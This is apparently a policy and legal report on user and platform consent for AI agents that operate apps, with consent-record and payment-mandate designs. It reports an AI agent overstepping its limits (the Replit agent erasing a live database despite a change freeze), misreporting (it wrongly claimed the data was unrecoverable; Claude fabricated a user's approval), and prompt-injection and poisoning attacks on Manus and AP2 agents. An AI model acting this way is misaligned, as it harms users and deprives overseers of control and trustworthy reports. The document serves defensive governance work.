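Permissions that users granted before the update remain valid. A user who gave Muse access to the whole disk in September keeps that access and sees none of the new warnings, even though such users were the reason for the change.

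### How users grant full access now

Users can still give an agent access to the full disk, but it takes longer. Mac developer Tsai (2026) describes the steps in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. The default button is "Choose Folders". A user who wants to go further must click "Bypass System Protections" and then a separate red "OK" for each type of data the app could reach before they can press the button that turns on Full Disk Access. They then enter their password and confirm again. From then on, the settings show an exclamation mark and a red stop sign beside the app.

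This is a deliberate act that easily meets the standard for express consent, and an agent that does not know the password would struggle to complete it alone. The row of red buttons is a less convincing way to inform people, because they readily approve prompts they see often. Viticci expects experienced users to click through the buttons happily.

Tsai's main complaint was that an app could not tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones it had been given access to. The developer had to send users to the settings and explain what to select, and Apple advised users who were unsure to contact the developer. Kevin Grant, another developer quoted by Tsai, doubted that users would understand the consequences of their choices and wanted the app to propose the combination it required. A confused user might well choose full access just to make the agent work. Tsai also wanted a read-only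 option. Without one, an app that only needs to search a folder can also damage its contents.

In early December, Apple dealt with part of this in the third test version of macOS 27.3. A feature called Private Folders lets an app request particular sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The prompts show how many emails or messages the app could reach (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*; AppleInsider, 2026, *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk*). People can grasp "40,000 emails" faster than "mail data". But the count doesn't show what the agent will do with the emails or where it will send them, so the provider's own notice has to explain both.

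Apple has removed the prompt for one kind of data. According to release notes quoted in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, macOS refuses by default when a program tries to open files belonging to another developer's app. The user can change this in the settings, but the program can't show a pop-up asking for access. This protects people who approve every prompt they see, which better wording would not do.

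### Google's limits on accessibility services

Google's restrictions focus on the accessibility service, which many phone agents use to read and operate other apps. 杨 reports that since January 2026, Google Play's policy has prohibited apps from using AI to read the screen and press buttons for the user. In Android 17, Advanced Protection Mode also automatically withdraws accessibility permission from apps that are not recognised accessibility tools. The mode is optional, but users who turn it on cannot make an exception for an agent they want to use.

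The train assistant could therefore pass the necessity test, get the passenger's express consent and still break Google Play's rules. Its provider would have to use an interface such as AppFunctions, a Google framework that lets developers declare what an agent may do in their apps. Apple's App Intents is similar. If the railway had not declared a rebooking function, the passenger would have to rebook by hand.

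Google's policy covers apps in its own store, which limits its effect in China, the country with the most disputes about screen-operating agents. China blocks Google's services, and Chinese phone makers run their own app stores, as Sacks explains. The policy would not cover an assistant like Doubao's, which comes with the phone and gets its input permission from the phone maker's system key. According to 杨, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi puts structured interfaces first and expects developers to adapt their apps, while OPPO and vivo combine system calls with simulated taps.

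### Do platform owners favour their own agents?

Apple and Google both offer assistants that compete with the agents they restrict. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman joked that Apple had started marketing its own agent two years early, according to 快科技's *苹果调整macOS权限机制* (2026). Gurman had previously reported that Apple was developing Siri to operate apps and carry out multi-step tasks.

There is evidence that Apple favours Siri over rival agents. Viticci notes that Siri already has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access but does not go through the same permission process or appear in the list of apps with that access. Heer adds that in macOS 27, Siri can reach an app unless the user excludes it. Rival agents need the user's permission first.

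The security case rests on real failures. 爱范儿 describes a flaw, disclosed by the company Salt Security, that let a hostile email make the agent Manus run code and reach the credentials for a victim's Gmail and Google Drive. In another incident, the blogger Matt Robb let Muse handle second-hand sales, and it gave a buyer his home address without his knowledge. These cases show that agents with broad access are dangerous, but they give less support to Apple's remedy of limiting access to Mac folders. Those limits would not have protected Google accounts that the user had connected to Manus, and Muse could have known the address without reading the disk.

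Viticci also argues that the changes may help Apple's rivals. Full Disk Access remains available, and someone who distrusts Meta or OpenAI can now try their agents on a single folder. Gruber had feared much harsher restrictions but concluded, in remarks Tsai quotes, that users had gained control over their Macs. Heer doubts that Apple acted to protect Siri, but he objects to a platform owner doing lawmakers' work. He also points out that iCloud's default backups hold message histories in a form Apple can decrypt, which exposes the people users correspond with as well as the users themselves.

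Apple's limits on other companies' agents look justified, but Siri's exemption is hard to defend on security grounds. Prompt injection comes from the text an agent reads, so a hostile email poses the same risk when Siri reads it, even though users may reasonably trust Apple with their data more than they trust a new company. Apple could show Siri in the same list, with the same folder limits and indicator, without making anyone less safe. Google's position raises the same problem, and the European Commission has already decided that Google must open some Android features to rival assistants.

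### Dual authorization

An operating system can let an agent tap in the railway's app without the railway's consent. In December 2025, the same month banks and platforms blocked the first Doubao phone, a Chinese industry guideline on agents that work across devices and the cloud established dual authorization. According to 杨, the guideline requires an agent to have permission from both the user and the app's operator, to identify itself in a way the operator can verify, and to work through standard interfaces. An agent that simulates a customer's taps meets none of these requirements unless its provider adds the means to do so.

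The China Software Industry Association had taken the opposite position two months earlier, in a standard under which third-party apps should not demand their own authorization. A provider could therefore follow one industry document and breach the other. The financial sector has since moved towards dual authorization, with an industry standard that bars agents from automatically operating a financial app's screen without the institution's permission. Work has also begun on a mandatory national standard that would cover agents' permissions and behaviour. It could settle the conflict for the whole market, since companies could not opt out.

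China's two largest payment platforms also have different rules for how their assistants use other companies' services within their apps. According to 张颖, WeChat's assistant can use a mini-program's services only after its developer opts in, as Meituan, JD.com and Ctrip have done. Alipay's assistant uses a merchant's interface if the merchant has built one. Otherwise, it reads the screen and simulates taps at the user's request, unless the merchant acts to prevent this.

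### The Guangzhou order

On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court heard what 杨 calls the first unfair-competition case involving an AI agent, and issued a conduct-preservation order at the hearing. Like a preliminary injunction in American law, such an order controls what a party may do while the case continues, and the final judgment may differ.

杨 takes the order to mean that the court recognized dual authorization, and infers that an agent operating other apps without their permission risks an injunction. Providers have good reason to take that risk seriously, but an interim order in one dispute cannot establish a rule for every agent. Unfair-competition cases depend heavily on what the defendant did and whom it harmed, so a court might treat an assistant that rebooks one ticket for one customer differently from a service that automates a competitor's app on a large scale.

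The Wuhan University scholar in the 第一财经 article argues against turning such rulings into a general rule. Chinese courts developed dual authorization case by case from the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, when no statute dealt with the question. The courts were correcting harm that had already occurred between particular competitors, whereas a general rule would require permission before any harm occurred. In 2025 the legislature added a more specific provision, Article 13(3), which forbids businesses to use improper means, such as fraud, coercion or getting around technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The scholar reads this as a rule about conduct that makes the platform's prior permission unnecessary.

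Operators could also use Article 13(3) against agents. If the railway's app blocks automated access and the assistant disguises its taps to get through, the railway could argue that the provider got around a technical protection. The outcome may depend on whether the block was reasonable. The provision concerns data, though, so it fits the assistant's screenshots better than its taps.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

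An American appeals court reached a result more favourable to agents in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. A customer who is signed in to Amazon can have the assistant search for products, compare prices, fill the basket and place the order. The assistant captures the user's screen and sends the images to a server, according to *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

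The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case back. Liang Chenying, a lecturer at a police university in Shanghai, explained the reasoning at a Fudan University seminar that 宁 covered. In the court's view, the customer accessed Amazon's servers using the assistant as a tool, and Perplexity did not enter them directly. Because the act is a criminal statute, courts interpret it narrowly, even in a civil dispute between companies. *AI开放接入已成全球竞争规则* (言, 2026) adds that sending screenshots to Perplexity did not amount to connecting to Amazon's servers. Customers who use their own accounts through a browser they chose are hard to describe as intruders.

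The ruling lifted a temporary ban but did not end the lawsuit. It interpreted only one statute, and a court might rule differently if a platform relied on its contract with the user or on competition law. Much also depends on how the agent works. OpenAI's cloud browser connects to a shop from a remote machine that the customer neither owns nor controls, so a court could find it harder to say that only the customer had gained access.

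言 presents the ruling as part of a worldwide move towards open access, which is more than the ruling can support. The Wuhan scholar treats foreign cases only as a sign of where the law may be heading. The Ninth Circuit's decision does not directly contradict the Guangzhou order. The American judges considered who had entered a computer system, while the Chinese case was about whether one business had competed unfairly with another, so an agent could pass the first test and fail the second.

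### Doubao's screen-automation protocol

ByteDance chose a middle course when it released the consumer version of its assistant on 14 September 2026. Under its Screen Automation Execution Protocol, or SAEP, developers can restrict the assistant across a whole app, on particular pages or for particular purposes, such as publishing a post. 张颖 lists seven kinds of restriction:

- banning the assistant from the whole app;
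- banning it from particular pages;
- blocking screenshots or simulated input;
- preventing it from changing content;
- limiting publication;
- limiting deletion;
- limiting its collection of coupons and other benefits.

For the first 30 days, the assistant could carry out complete tasks only in the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those of companies that had expressly agreed, such as the ride-hailing service Caocao. After that, ByteDance would extend this to apps whose developers had not replied, in stages according to risk. It promised never to operate an app whose developer had refused. The developers of 151 apps had refused by the time the notice period ended in mid-October.

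The protocol gives developers more choice than they had in December 2025, when their only defence was to block the phone. A railway could let an assistant search for trains but keep it off the cancellation page, instead of logging out every passenger who uses one. Zhang Yunquan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yang that this approach treated app developers as partners.

Zhang had reservations about treating silence as permission. A small developer may never hear of the protocol, and one that discovers a problem later may have lost money before it refuses. Zhang would have the assistant keep asking before it enters an app, even after the 30 days. 杨 adds that requiring thousands of developers to opt out places the work on companies that never asked for the assistant. Under an opt-in system, however, small developers may lack the money to adapt their apps, and their customers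 would then have no agent access at all.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Under Article 140 of the Civil Code, silence counts as agreement only in exceptional cases, and a developer who has never dealt with ByteDance does not easily fit any of them. 张颖 thinks the protocol's validity will depend on whether the notice was adequate, whether developers can refuse without any burden, and whether automation helps or harms the app. If the law did not require developers' permission, the protocol would be a courtesy and their silence would not matter.

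Developers also have to trust that the restrictions work. Sui Gang, director of the security research group 404 Lab, notes that, according to the protocol, whether the system can fully enforce limits on particular purposes depends on the software version. Sui regards the protocol as a repair after a crisis rather than security design. If a version cannot enforce a limit on deletion, that limit is only an instruction to the model. A ban on simulated input is safer if the phone itself blocks the taps.

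### Should the app's operator have a say?

The strongest argument for dual authorization comes from fraud control, because a customer's consent does not help a bank tell an agent's taps from the customer's or a thief's. Large-scale automation can also strain a platform's risk controls, which the Wuhan scholar accepts as a legitimate concern despite favouring user authorization alone.

An operator also holds data about people other than the user. A chat app shows friends' messages, and a shared file may contain a whole team's details. None of these people agreed to let an agent read their data, and the operator may be the only party able to object on their behalf. But an operator that objects may be protecting its advertising revenue, and its permission does not replace these people's consent. If WeChat admitted an agent in return for payment, for example, the friends whose messages the agent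 read would be no better protected.

Dual authorization can also reduce the need for high-risk privileges. An operator that agrees to work with an agent can offer it an interface limited to particular tasks, so the agent does not need to read the screen or simulate taps. If a rule makes the operator's permission irrelevant, agents can continue to work through the screen, which requires the broadest privileges.

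Supporters of requiring only the user's authorization argue that if a passenger may lawfully press "search" in an airline's app, it seems odd for the same press to become unlawful when an agent does it at the passenger's request. The Wuhan scholar compares the agent to a representative under the Civil Code, whose acts count as the user's own if they are within the authority given. The scholar also notes that the Personal Information Protection Law gives the right of consent to the person the data describes and does not give the platform a separate right of consent. People who find apps hardest to use, such as an elderly patient booking a hospital appointment or someone with a disability using a complicated screen, would lose most if every app could refuse their agent.

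The comparison has limits because an agent can press "search" thousands of times an hour and read everything on the page, while the user looks only at the price. The scholar therefore restricts the user's authorization to what the task requires. Platforms would be allowed to detect abnormal logins and block excessive requests, but not to block an agent merely because it is a machine. If a platform's user agreement bans all agents, the scholar suggests challenging the ban under the Civil Code's rules on unfair standard terms.

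The other main argument concerns competition, since giving every app a veto would let an established platform decide whether a rival's agent works. In a similar dispute in June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore other companies' general-purpose assistants' access to WhatsApp's business interface on the earlier terms while it investigated a possible abuse of dominance. Meta had barred the assistants and later offered to admit them for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. The case concerned an interface Meta had previously opened, so it does not establish that an agent may operate any app's screen.

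Chinese competition law offers a weaker remedy. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law told the Fudan seminar that a dominant platform might break the Anti-Monopoly Law by refusing agents without good reason. Jiang Guoqiang, a lawyer who also spoke, pointed out that dominance is hard to prove in China. A small agent provider could run out of money long before winning a case.

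Most speakers at the seminar opposed a general rule requiring the platform's permission but accepted stricter rules for payments and other sensitive acts. The lawyer Chi Cheng proposed sorting tasks by risk, so that the agent could book tickets and search for information on its own, but the user would have to make or separately confirm any transfer of assets. Yang would divide apps in a similar way, requiring prior permission in finance, payments and healthcare and allowing limited opt-out systems elsewhere.

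### What the rules would mean for the train assistant

All these rules require the passenger's own authorization. They differ in what happens when the railway is silent or objects.

| Rule | Railway agrees | Railway does not reply | Railway refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual authorization | The assistant may work within the limits both have set | It may not use the app | It may not use the app |
| User authorization alone | It may work within the passenger's limits | It may work within the passenger's limits | It may still work, unless the railway has a sound security reason |
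| Doubao's protocol | It may work within the limits both have set | ByteDance may open the app in stages after 30 days | It may not use the app |

Under dual authorization, the assistant can rebook the passenger's ticket only if both she and the railway have agreed, and the railway would have made its decision months earlier. If the railway agreed, it could give the assistant a function that only exchanges one ticket for another, and the provider would no longer need to ask her for screen access. If the railway never replied, she would have to rebook by hand, even though she had consented and the provider had done everything else correctly. The railway might have a good reason to withhold permission, since thousands of assistants could try to take the same seats within seconds of a cancellation, ahead of passengers rebooking by hand. It might also simply prefer customers to use its own assistant.

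If only the user's authorization were required, the assistant could start at once, but it would have to read the screen and simulate taps wherever the railway offered no interface. The provider would be more responsible for keeping the assistant inside the app and away from other people's messages. The railway could still slow down requests when there were too many, or ask the passenger to prove who she was.

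Chi classes ticket booking as low-risk, which suits reserving a seat but not cancelling one. A risk-based rule should therefore assess each action rather than the type of app, whether or not the railway has agreed to let the assistant use its app.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would address much of the operators' complaint without giving every operator a veto. The railway could then tell the assistant from a ticket tout's software and trace a wrong cancellation to the right company. But identification also makes agents easier to block, since a platform's operator could shut out a rival's agent by name with one setting. Banks should probably keep the right to refuse agents, because they have to protect money that might not be recoverable after a mistaken transfer. A railway has less need for that right, and requiring it to give a regulator a security reason for each refusal would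 prevent it from denying passengers an assistant merely to promote its own.

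## Recording, limiting and withdrawing consent

If the railway traces a wrongly cancelled ticket to the passenger's assistant, the assistant's provider will probably say that she allowed it to use the railway's app, and may have to prove this. She may remember agreeing to something narrower, and the provider may have changed its notice since she agreed.

### Why the provider needs proof

Article 7(1) of the GDPR requires an organisation that relies on consent to process personal data to be able to demonstrate that the person gave it, so the person doesn't have to prove that they refused. According to the consultancy Aphaia, this duty lasts as long as the organisation processes the data.

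Organisations must also show that people can refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary of its guidelines (EDPB, 2026). A timestamped "yes" doesn't prove this, so the provider also needs evidence of how the screen looked, including the "No" button, and of what the assistant still does for someone who presses it. For online consent, the board suggests keeping information about the session, documentation of the consent process at the time and a copy of what the person saw, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows*.

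China's Personal Information Protection Law has no article worded like Article 7(1), but several of its provisions have a similar effect. Under Article 69, a company that harms someone by infringing their rights in personal information must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Article 54 requires regular compliance audits, and Article 63 lets regulators inspect and copy a company's records. A provider with no evidence of consent would be in a weak position in all three situations. However, Article 69 suits a claim over a leaked identity number better than one over a cancelled ticket, and a dispute about the ticket alone would probably be decided under contract law.

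### A complete record for the train assistant

The table shows a record of the passenger's consent to let the assistant use the railway's app. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Why the provider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | No. 4471, format version 2 | To find the record and interpret it later |
| User | Pseudonym P-58213, linked to her account in a separate file | To show who agreed without exposing her name to every reader |
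| Provider | Lantern Assistants, Beijing, with contact details | To show which company she authorised |
| Agent and version | Train assistant 4.2, using Northlake model 3.1 | To show which software she authorised |
| Privilege | Capture the screen and simulate taps in the railway's app | To show what the software could do |
| Purpose | Replace her ticket for the 19:40 on 20 November 2026 | To detect later use for something else |
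| Data | Name, identity number, journeys | To show that she agreed to the use of sensitive information |
| Exact text shown | Notice version 7, in Chinese, stored in full with a picture of the screen | To show what she knew and how she could refuse |
| Act of agreement | Pressed "Allow", which was not preselected, then gave her fingerprint | To show that she acted, and not the assistant |
| Time | 20 November 2026, 18:42:10, Beijing time | To show that consent came before access |
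| Scope | The railway's app only; no payments; she confirms any cancellation | To mark the limits of her consent |
| Expiry | When the booking is complete, or at midnight if that is sooner | To end access without relying on her to remember |
| Storage | Pictures on the phone until the booking is complete | To show when the provider should have deleted them |
| Withdrawal | Method: Settings > Assistant > Railway. Not used. Access expired at 18:51 | To show how she could stop and when access ended |

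Record no. 4472 covers the pictures the assistant sends to Northlake AI in Singapore. It has its own question, answer and deletion date because sending the pictures abroad requires separate consent.

The provider should store the notice itself, because a link to its current privacy policy will show different text after the next update. It should also record the limits that the phone enforced. Otherwise, an investigator will know that the provider promised to keep the assistant inside the railway's app, but not whether anything enforced that limit.

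### The ISO/IEC specification

ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023), known as TS 27560, gives organisations a common structure for consent records. An organisation must keep the version of the notice it presented and record when and how it presented the notice and obtained consent. It must also store these records in a way that gives assurance that nobody has altered them. The required entries include an identifier for the person, the purpose, where the organisation stores the data and for how long.

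Pandit, Krog and Lindquist (2024), in *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV*, compare the specification's fields with the GDPR. The specification requires a period of validity, for which they find no clause in the regulation. It makes the legal basis optional, although the GDPR requires organisations to state it. An optional field for the impact assessment would let an agent provider link each consent to the risk assessment behind it.

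Pandit and colleagues list no fields for an agent's version or its system permissions, since the specification deals with consent to the use of data. Organisations may design their own format if they publish it or refer to a published one, so a provider can add both fields. The provider also has to decide how to group consents. When one record contains several purposes, the recorded event applies to all of them, so separate records are safer for the passenger's two answers.

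The specification also describes a consent receipt, which the organisation gives to the user. The receipt should contain enough information for her to complain to a regulator even if the organisation no longer has the original record. However, Pandit and colleagues found that the receipt has only two required fields, an identifier and the format version, and the organisation decides what else to include. The assistant's provider should therefore give her a full copy of the record.

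A record in this format proves little on its own, because the company fills it in and can enter false information in the correct format. It is stronger evidence when the passenger holds a matching receipt from the time. The specification also doesn't define how companies exchange records, so two companies that follow it may be unable to read each other's files automatically. The specification was being revised in July 2026, according to StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies*.

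### Tying an approval to one act

Record no. 4471 lets the assistant work in the railway's app, but the passenger still has to approve the ticket exchange. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent systems, describes how software can tie such an approval to one exact action.

The assistant first prepares a request to exchange seat 7A on the 19:40 train for seat 3F on the 20:15, with an extra 35 yuan payable to the railway, but does not carry it out. Software outside the model checks that the seats exist and that the provider's rules allow the exchange. It then computes a hash of the details, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The passenger sees the details and approves them. Her approval contains the hash, her identity, an expiry time and a random number that the system will accept only once. In the lecture's example, an approval lasts 15 minutes.

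Just before the exchange, the software checks that

H(act now) = H(act approved), time now < expiry time, and the random number is unused

where H is the hash function. It also checks the facts behind her decision, such as whether seat 3F is still on hold. If the price has risen to 45 yuan, the hashes differ and the assistant has to ask again. After the exchange, the software writes a receipt with the railway's booking number, the seat and the price, and compares it with what she approved.

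Many products ask the user to approve a goal instead of each step. If a traveller's request to "get me home tonight" counted as approval of every step that might serve that goal, the assistant could give up her seat before finding another, buy a business-class ticket or pass her identity number to a reseller, even though she had agreed to none of these.

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit was building software for SaaStr, a business community. On the ninth day of the project, despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes, it ran a command that erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent had a credential that worked on the live system, and nobody had seen the exact command before it ran. The agent then wrongly wrote that nobody could restore the data. If the system had blocked the command until a person approved that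 exact command, the person could have refused it.

Even when a request for approval states exactly what the assistant will do, the passenger may tap "yes" without reading the seat number. The assistant may also be working while she is asleep. If the only train costs more than she allowed, it has to stop and leave the proposal for the morning, because a lack of response is not permission.

### What signed payment mandates prove

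Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to purchases. Google published it in 2025 and released a second version in April 2026. Under that version's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the railway would sign an offer for seat 3F at 35 yuan. The assistant would then prepare two mandates, which are signed authorisations. The Checkout Mandate shows the railway that the assistant may buy this ticket, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the assistant may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the railway's offer, so neither works for a different ticket. The passenger approves both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate. The railway and the payment company return signed receipts.

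For overnight rebooking, she would approve open mandates with limits such as a maximum price. These are tied to the assistant's cryptographic key, so other software can't use them. When the assistant finds a ticket, it signs closed mandates for that purchase, and the railway and payment companies check them against her limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

In a dispute, an investigator can check the signatures and recompute the hashes. If everything matches, the mandates are good evidence of what the railway offered and what the signer approved, and that nobody changed either afterwards. However, the signer may not be the passenger, because AP2 also accepts a signature from a trusted agent provider. That signature shows only that the provider's system recorded her approval, and a faulty system or a dishonest provider could produce a valid signature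 even if she never gave it.

A valid signature also can't show that the assistant prepared the right purchase. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to the second version and rated eight as high-risk. No complete public deployment was available, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. In one of these threats, which scored 7.2 out of 10, an attacker poisons the material that an agent reads before anyone signs. The user or agent then signs the wrong purchase, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found the same gap in the first version, which checked signatures but could not guarantee that the information behind a mandate was trustworthy.

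*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examines the separate danger of reuse, in which someone replays a mandate or attaches it to a different context. The second version added defences, but the companies receiving mandates have to apply them. Aviv and colleagues rated replay at 6.3 for a single agent and higher, at 6.7, for a group, because several agents could use one authorisation at the same time.

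Most banks can't yet rely on such evidence. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. The FIDO Alliance (2026), which develops login standards, is working on specifications that draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system. Even when these are ready, mandates will cover purchases but not screen reading, so an agent provider will still need a consent record.

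### When consent lapses

Consent covers what the passenger agreed to, so changing any of its main terms can end it. Using pictures of her bookings to recommend hotels would be a new purpose, so Article 14 of the Chinese law requires the provider to ask her again. The consent in record no. 4471 also doesn't cover a wider privilege, such as access to a second app, even if the purpose is still to get her home.

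The provider can reasonably keep the existing consent when an update leaves the agent's abilities, data, recipients and risks much as the notice described them, because asking again after every software fix would cause approval fatigue. It should ask again if the update lets the assistant cancel tickets unattended, or if a different company's model will receive the pictures. A new model may also require a new risk assessment, and if that assessment finds a serious risk that the notice left out, the old consent is no longer adequately informed. When another company takes over the provider in a merger, Article 22 requires that users be told the new company's name and contact details. The new owner needs fresh consent if it changes the purpose or method.

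Consent can also become outdated. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit, but the European Data Protection Board recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals, which depend on the context, the original scope and what the person expects. Consent for one booking can end with that booking. If the passenger lets the assistant rebook every cancelled train, consent might end after three months, or sooner if she stops using the function. Renewal requires another deliberate act, so a message saying that access will continue unless she objects is not enough.

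### What withdrawal has to stop

Article 15 of the Chinese law requires a convenient way to withdraw consent. Article 7 of the GDPR, as ISW Legal summarises it, requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. If the passenger granted access with one tap and a fingerprint, the provider can't make her call customer service to remove it. The switch for removing access should be built into the phone rather than the assistant, so that it works even if an injected instruction has taken control of the assistant.

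Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier handling unlawful under either law. The assistant should stop before its next tap, drop any queued work and tell helper agents to stop. But an abrupt stop could leave the passenger without a seat if the assistant has cancelled one ticket and not yet bought another. The assistant can't continue without her consent, so software that no longer reads the app should tell her the state of her booking: "Your 19:40 ticket is cancelled. Seat 3F on the 20:15 is on hold until 18:57. Open the railway's app to pay."

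The provider also has to remove stored logins. It should delete the saved session from the phone and ask the railway to end that session, because a copy on a server may still work. It must cancel any open payment mandate too. A short expiry limits how long the mandate stays usable if the cancellation message doesn't reach a payment company.

Article 47 of the Chinese law requires a company to delete personal information when someone withdraws consent, without waiting for a request. If another law requires the company to keep the information, or deletion is technically difficult, the company may only store and protect it. The GDPR also generally requires erasure if the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The passenger can't recall pictures that have already gone to Singapore, but the provider must have Northlake delete them now rather than on day 30. If Northlake had used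 them to train a model, deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned, which is a good reason to keep such pictures out of training.

The provider usually has to keep the consent record after consent is withdrawn. Without it, the provider couldn't show that its earlier handling of the data was lawful, and the GDPR lets organisations keep data they need for legal claims. The provider should add the time of withdrawal and of each later step, such as the end of the railway session and Northlake's confirmation of deletion. A reader could then see, for example, a six-hour gap between the withdrawal and the last captured picture.

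### Comparing the record with the action log

A consent record lists what the user allowed, and an action log lists what the agent did. For each action, the log should give the time, the app, the button pressed or value set, the software version, the approval that the agent relied on and the result. Software outside the model, such as the phone's own software, should write the log, because an agent's own account is poor evidence. The Replit agent was wrong about whether anyone could restore the database, and in the case described earlier Claude fabricated a user's approval.

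Suppose that a week later the passenger has a ticket for the 07:10, which arrives at 08:30. Before going to bed, she authorises the assistant to rebook her if the railway cancels that train. In the morning, she finds a 90-yuan charge and a ticket for the 06:20, although the 07:10 is running normally. She disputes the payment, and an investigator collects the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it contains | What follows |
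|---|---|---|
| Consent record | Rebook only if the railway cancels the 07:10; arrive before nine; pay at most 100 yuan more | She authorised payment under a condition |
| Payment mandate and receipt | 90 yuan to the railway, with valid signatures | The price was within her limit |
| Bank's record | 90 yuan to the railway at 02:14 | The bank charged the approved amount |
| Action log | Captured a pop-up about a cancellation at 02:11; exchanged the ticket at 02:14 | The assistant acted on the pop-up |
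| Railway's record | No cancellation and no such notice | The condition was never met |

The payment was outside her consent even though every signature was valid. If the provider had kept only the mandate, it could have cited her 100-yuan limit and appeared to be in the right. A second failure is also visible in the log, because the provider's safeguards should have kept pop-ups out of the captured images. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so the railway could have checked for a real cancellation before accepting the mandate.

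Different entries would change the investigation. If the mandate was for 90 yuan and the bank had taken 190, the investigator would look at the railway and the payment companies. If the log had no entry at 02:14, someone else might have used the assistant's key, or the log might be incomplete. If the recorded instruction was "rebook me if anything changes", the dispute would depend on whether the notice explained what that meant, and the stored text and screenshot would be the most important evidence.

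Several companies hold this evidence, so they need a shared transaction number to match their entries. Speakers at the Fudan seminar that 宁 covered warned that longer chains of authorisation make it harder to secure evidence and establish facts in criminal cases. The passenger shouldn't have to wait while the companies argue. She can approach the licensed institution first, since 刘 reports that the Chinese payment pact gives such institutions the main responsibility for the security of users' accounts and funds.

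### Keeping logs from becoming a second privacy problem

The lawyer Chi Cheng told the same seminar that agent makers need complete operation logs for personal-information audits. A log that stored every screen would be complete, but it would also hold the passenger's identity number, her journeys and perhaps her brother's message about his divorce. An attacker who stole it could learn more than the assistant needed for any single task. European regulators have warned against this kind of excess. According to Bird & Bird's *Consent*, proof of consent should involve only enough data to show that the person consented.

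The provider can expose less private information by recording events instead of screenshots. A record such as "Pressed 'exchange ticket' for booking 8831 at 02:14" is enough for most disputes and exposes no chats. Without screenshots, however, an investigator may be unable to see why the assistant misread a page. A reasonable compromise is to keep screenshots only of steps that change a booking or spend money, with unrelated areas blacked out. AP2 similarly requires an agent to show each company only the parts of an open mandate that the company needs to check the purchase.

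Different records need different retention periods. Article 19 of the Chinese law requires the shortest period necessary for the purpose. Article 56 requires records of the handling to be kept for at least three years but doesn't specify how detailed they must be, so it hardly justifies keeping every picture that long. The provider might delete pictures after 30 days, detailed logs after six months, and consent records three years after the consent ends, in line with China's general three-year limit for civil claims. If there is a dispute, the provider should suspend deletion only for the entries involved.

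Few people need to read the log. Support staff could see that a booking changed without seeing the passenger's identity number, and an investigator could open the full entry after giving a reason, which the system would also record. The passenger should be able to see her own entries, since Article 45 gives people the right to consult and copy their information. The assistant should not be able to edit the log and should rarely need to read it.

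Tamper-evident storage makes later changes detectable. A common method links each entry to the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and hₙ is the new one. If someone changes the entry for 02:11, its hash changes and so does every later hash. A provider that controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party or include it in the passenger's receipt. That copy reveals later changes to the entries it covers, but not entries that were false when the software wrote them or actions it never logged.

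The provider can still delete old entries if it builds the chain from hashes of the entries and keeps only those hashes. It must add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could recover a deleted identity number by hashing every possible number until one matched. The provider should destroy the random value along with the entry.
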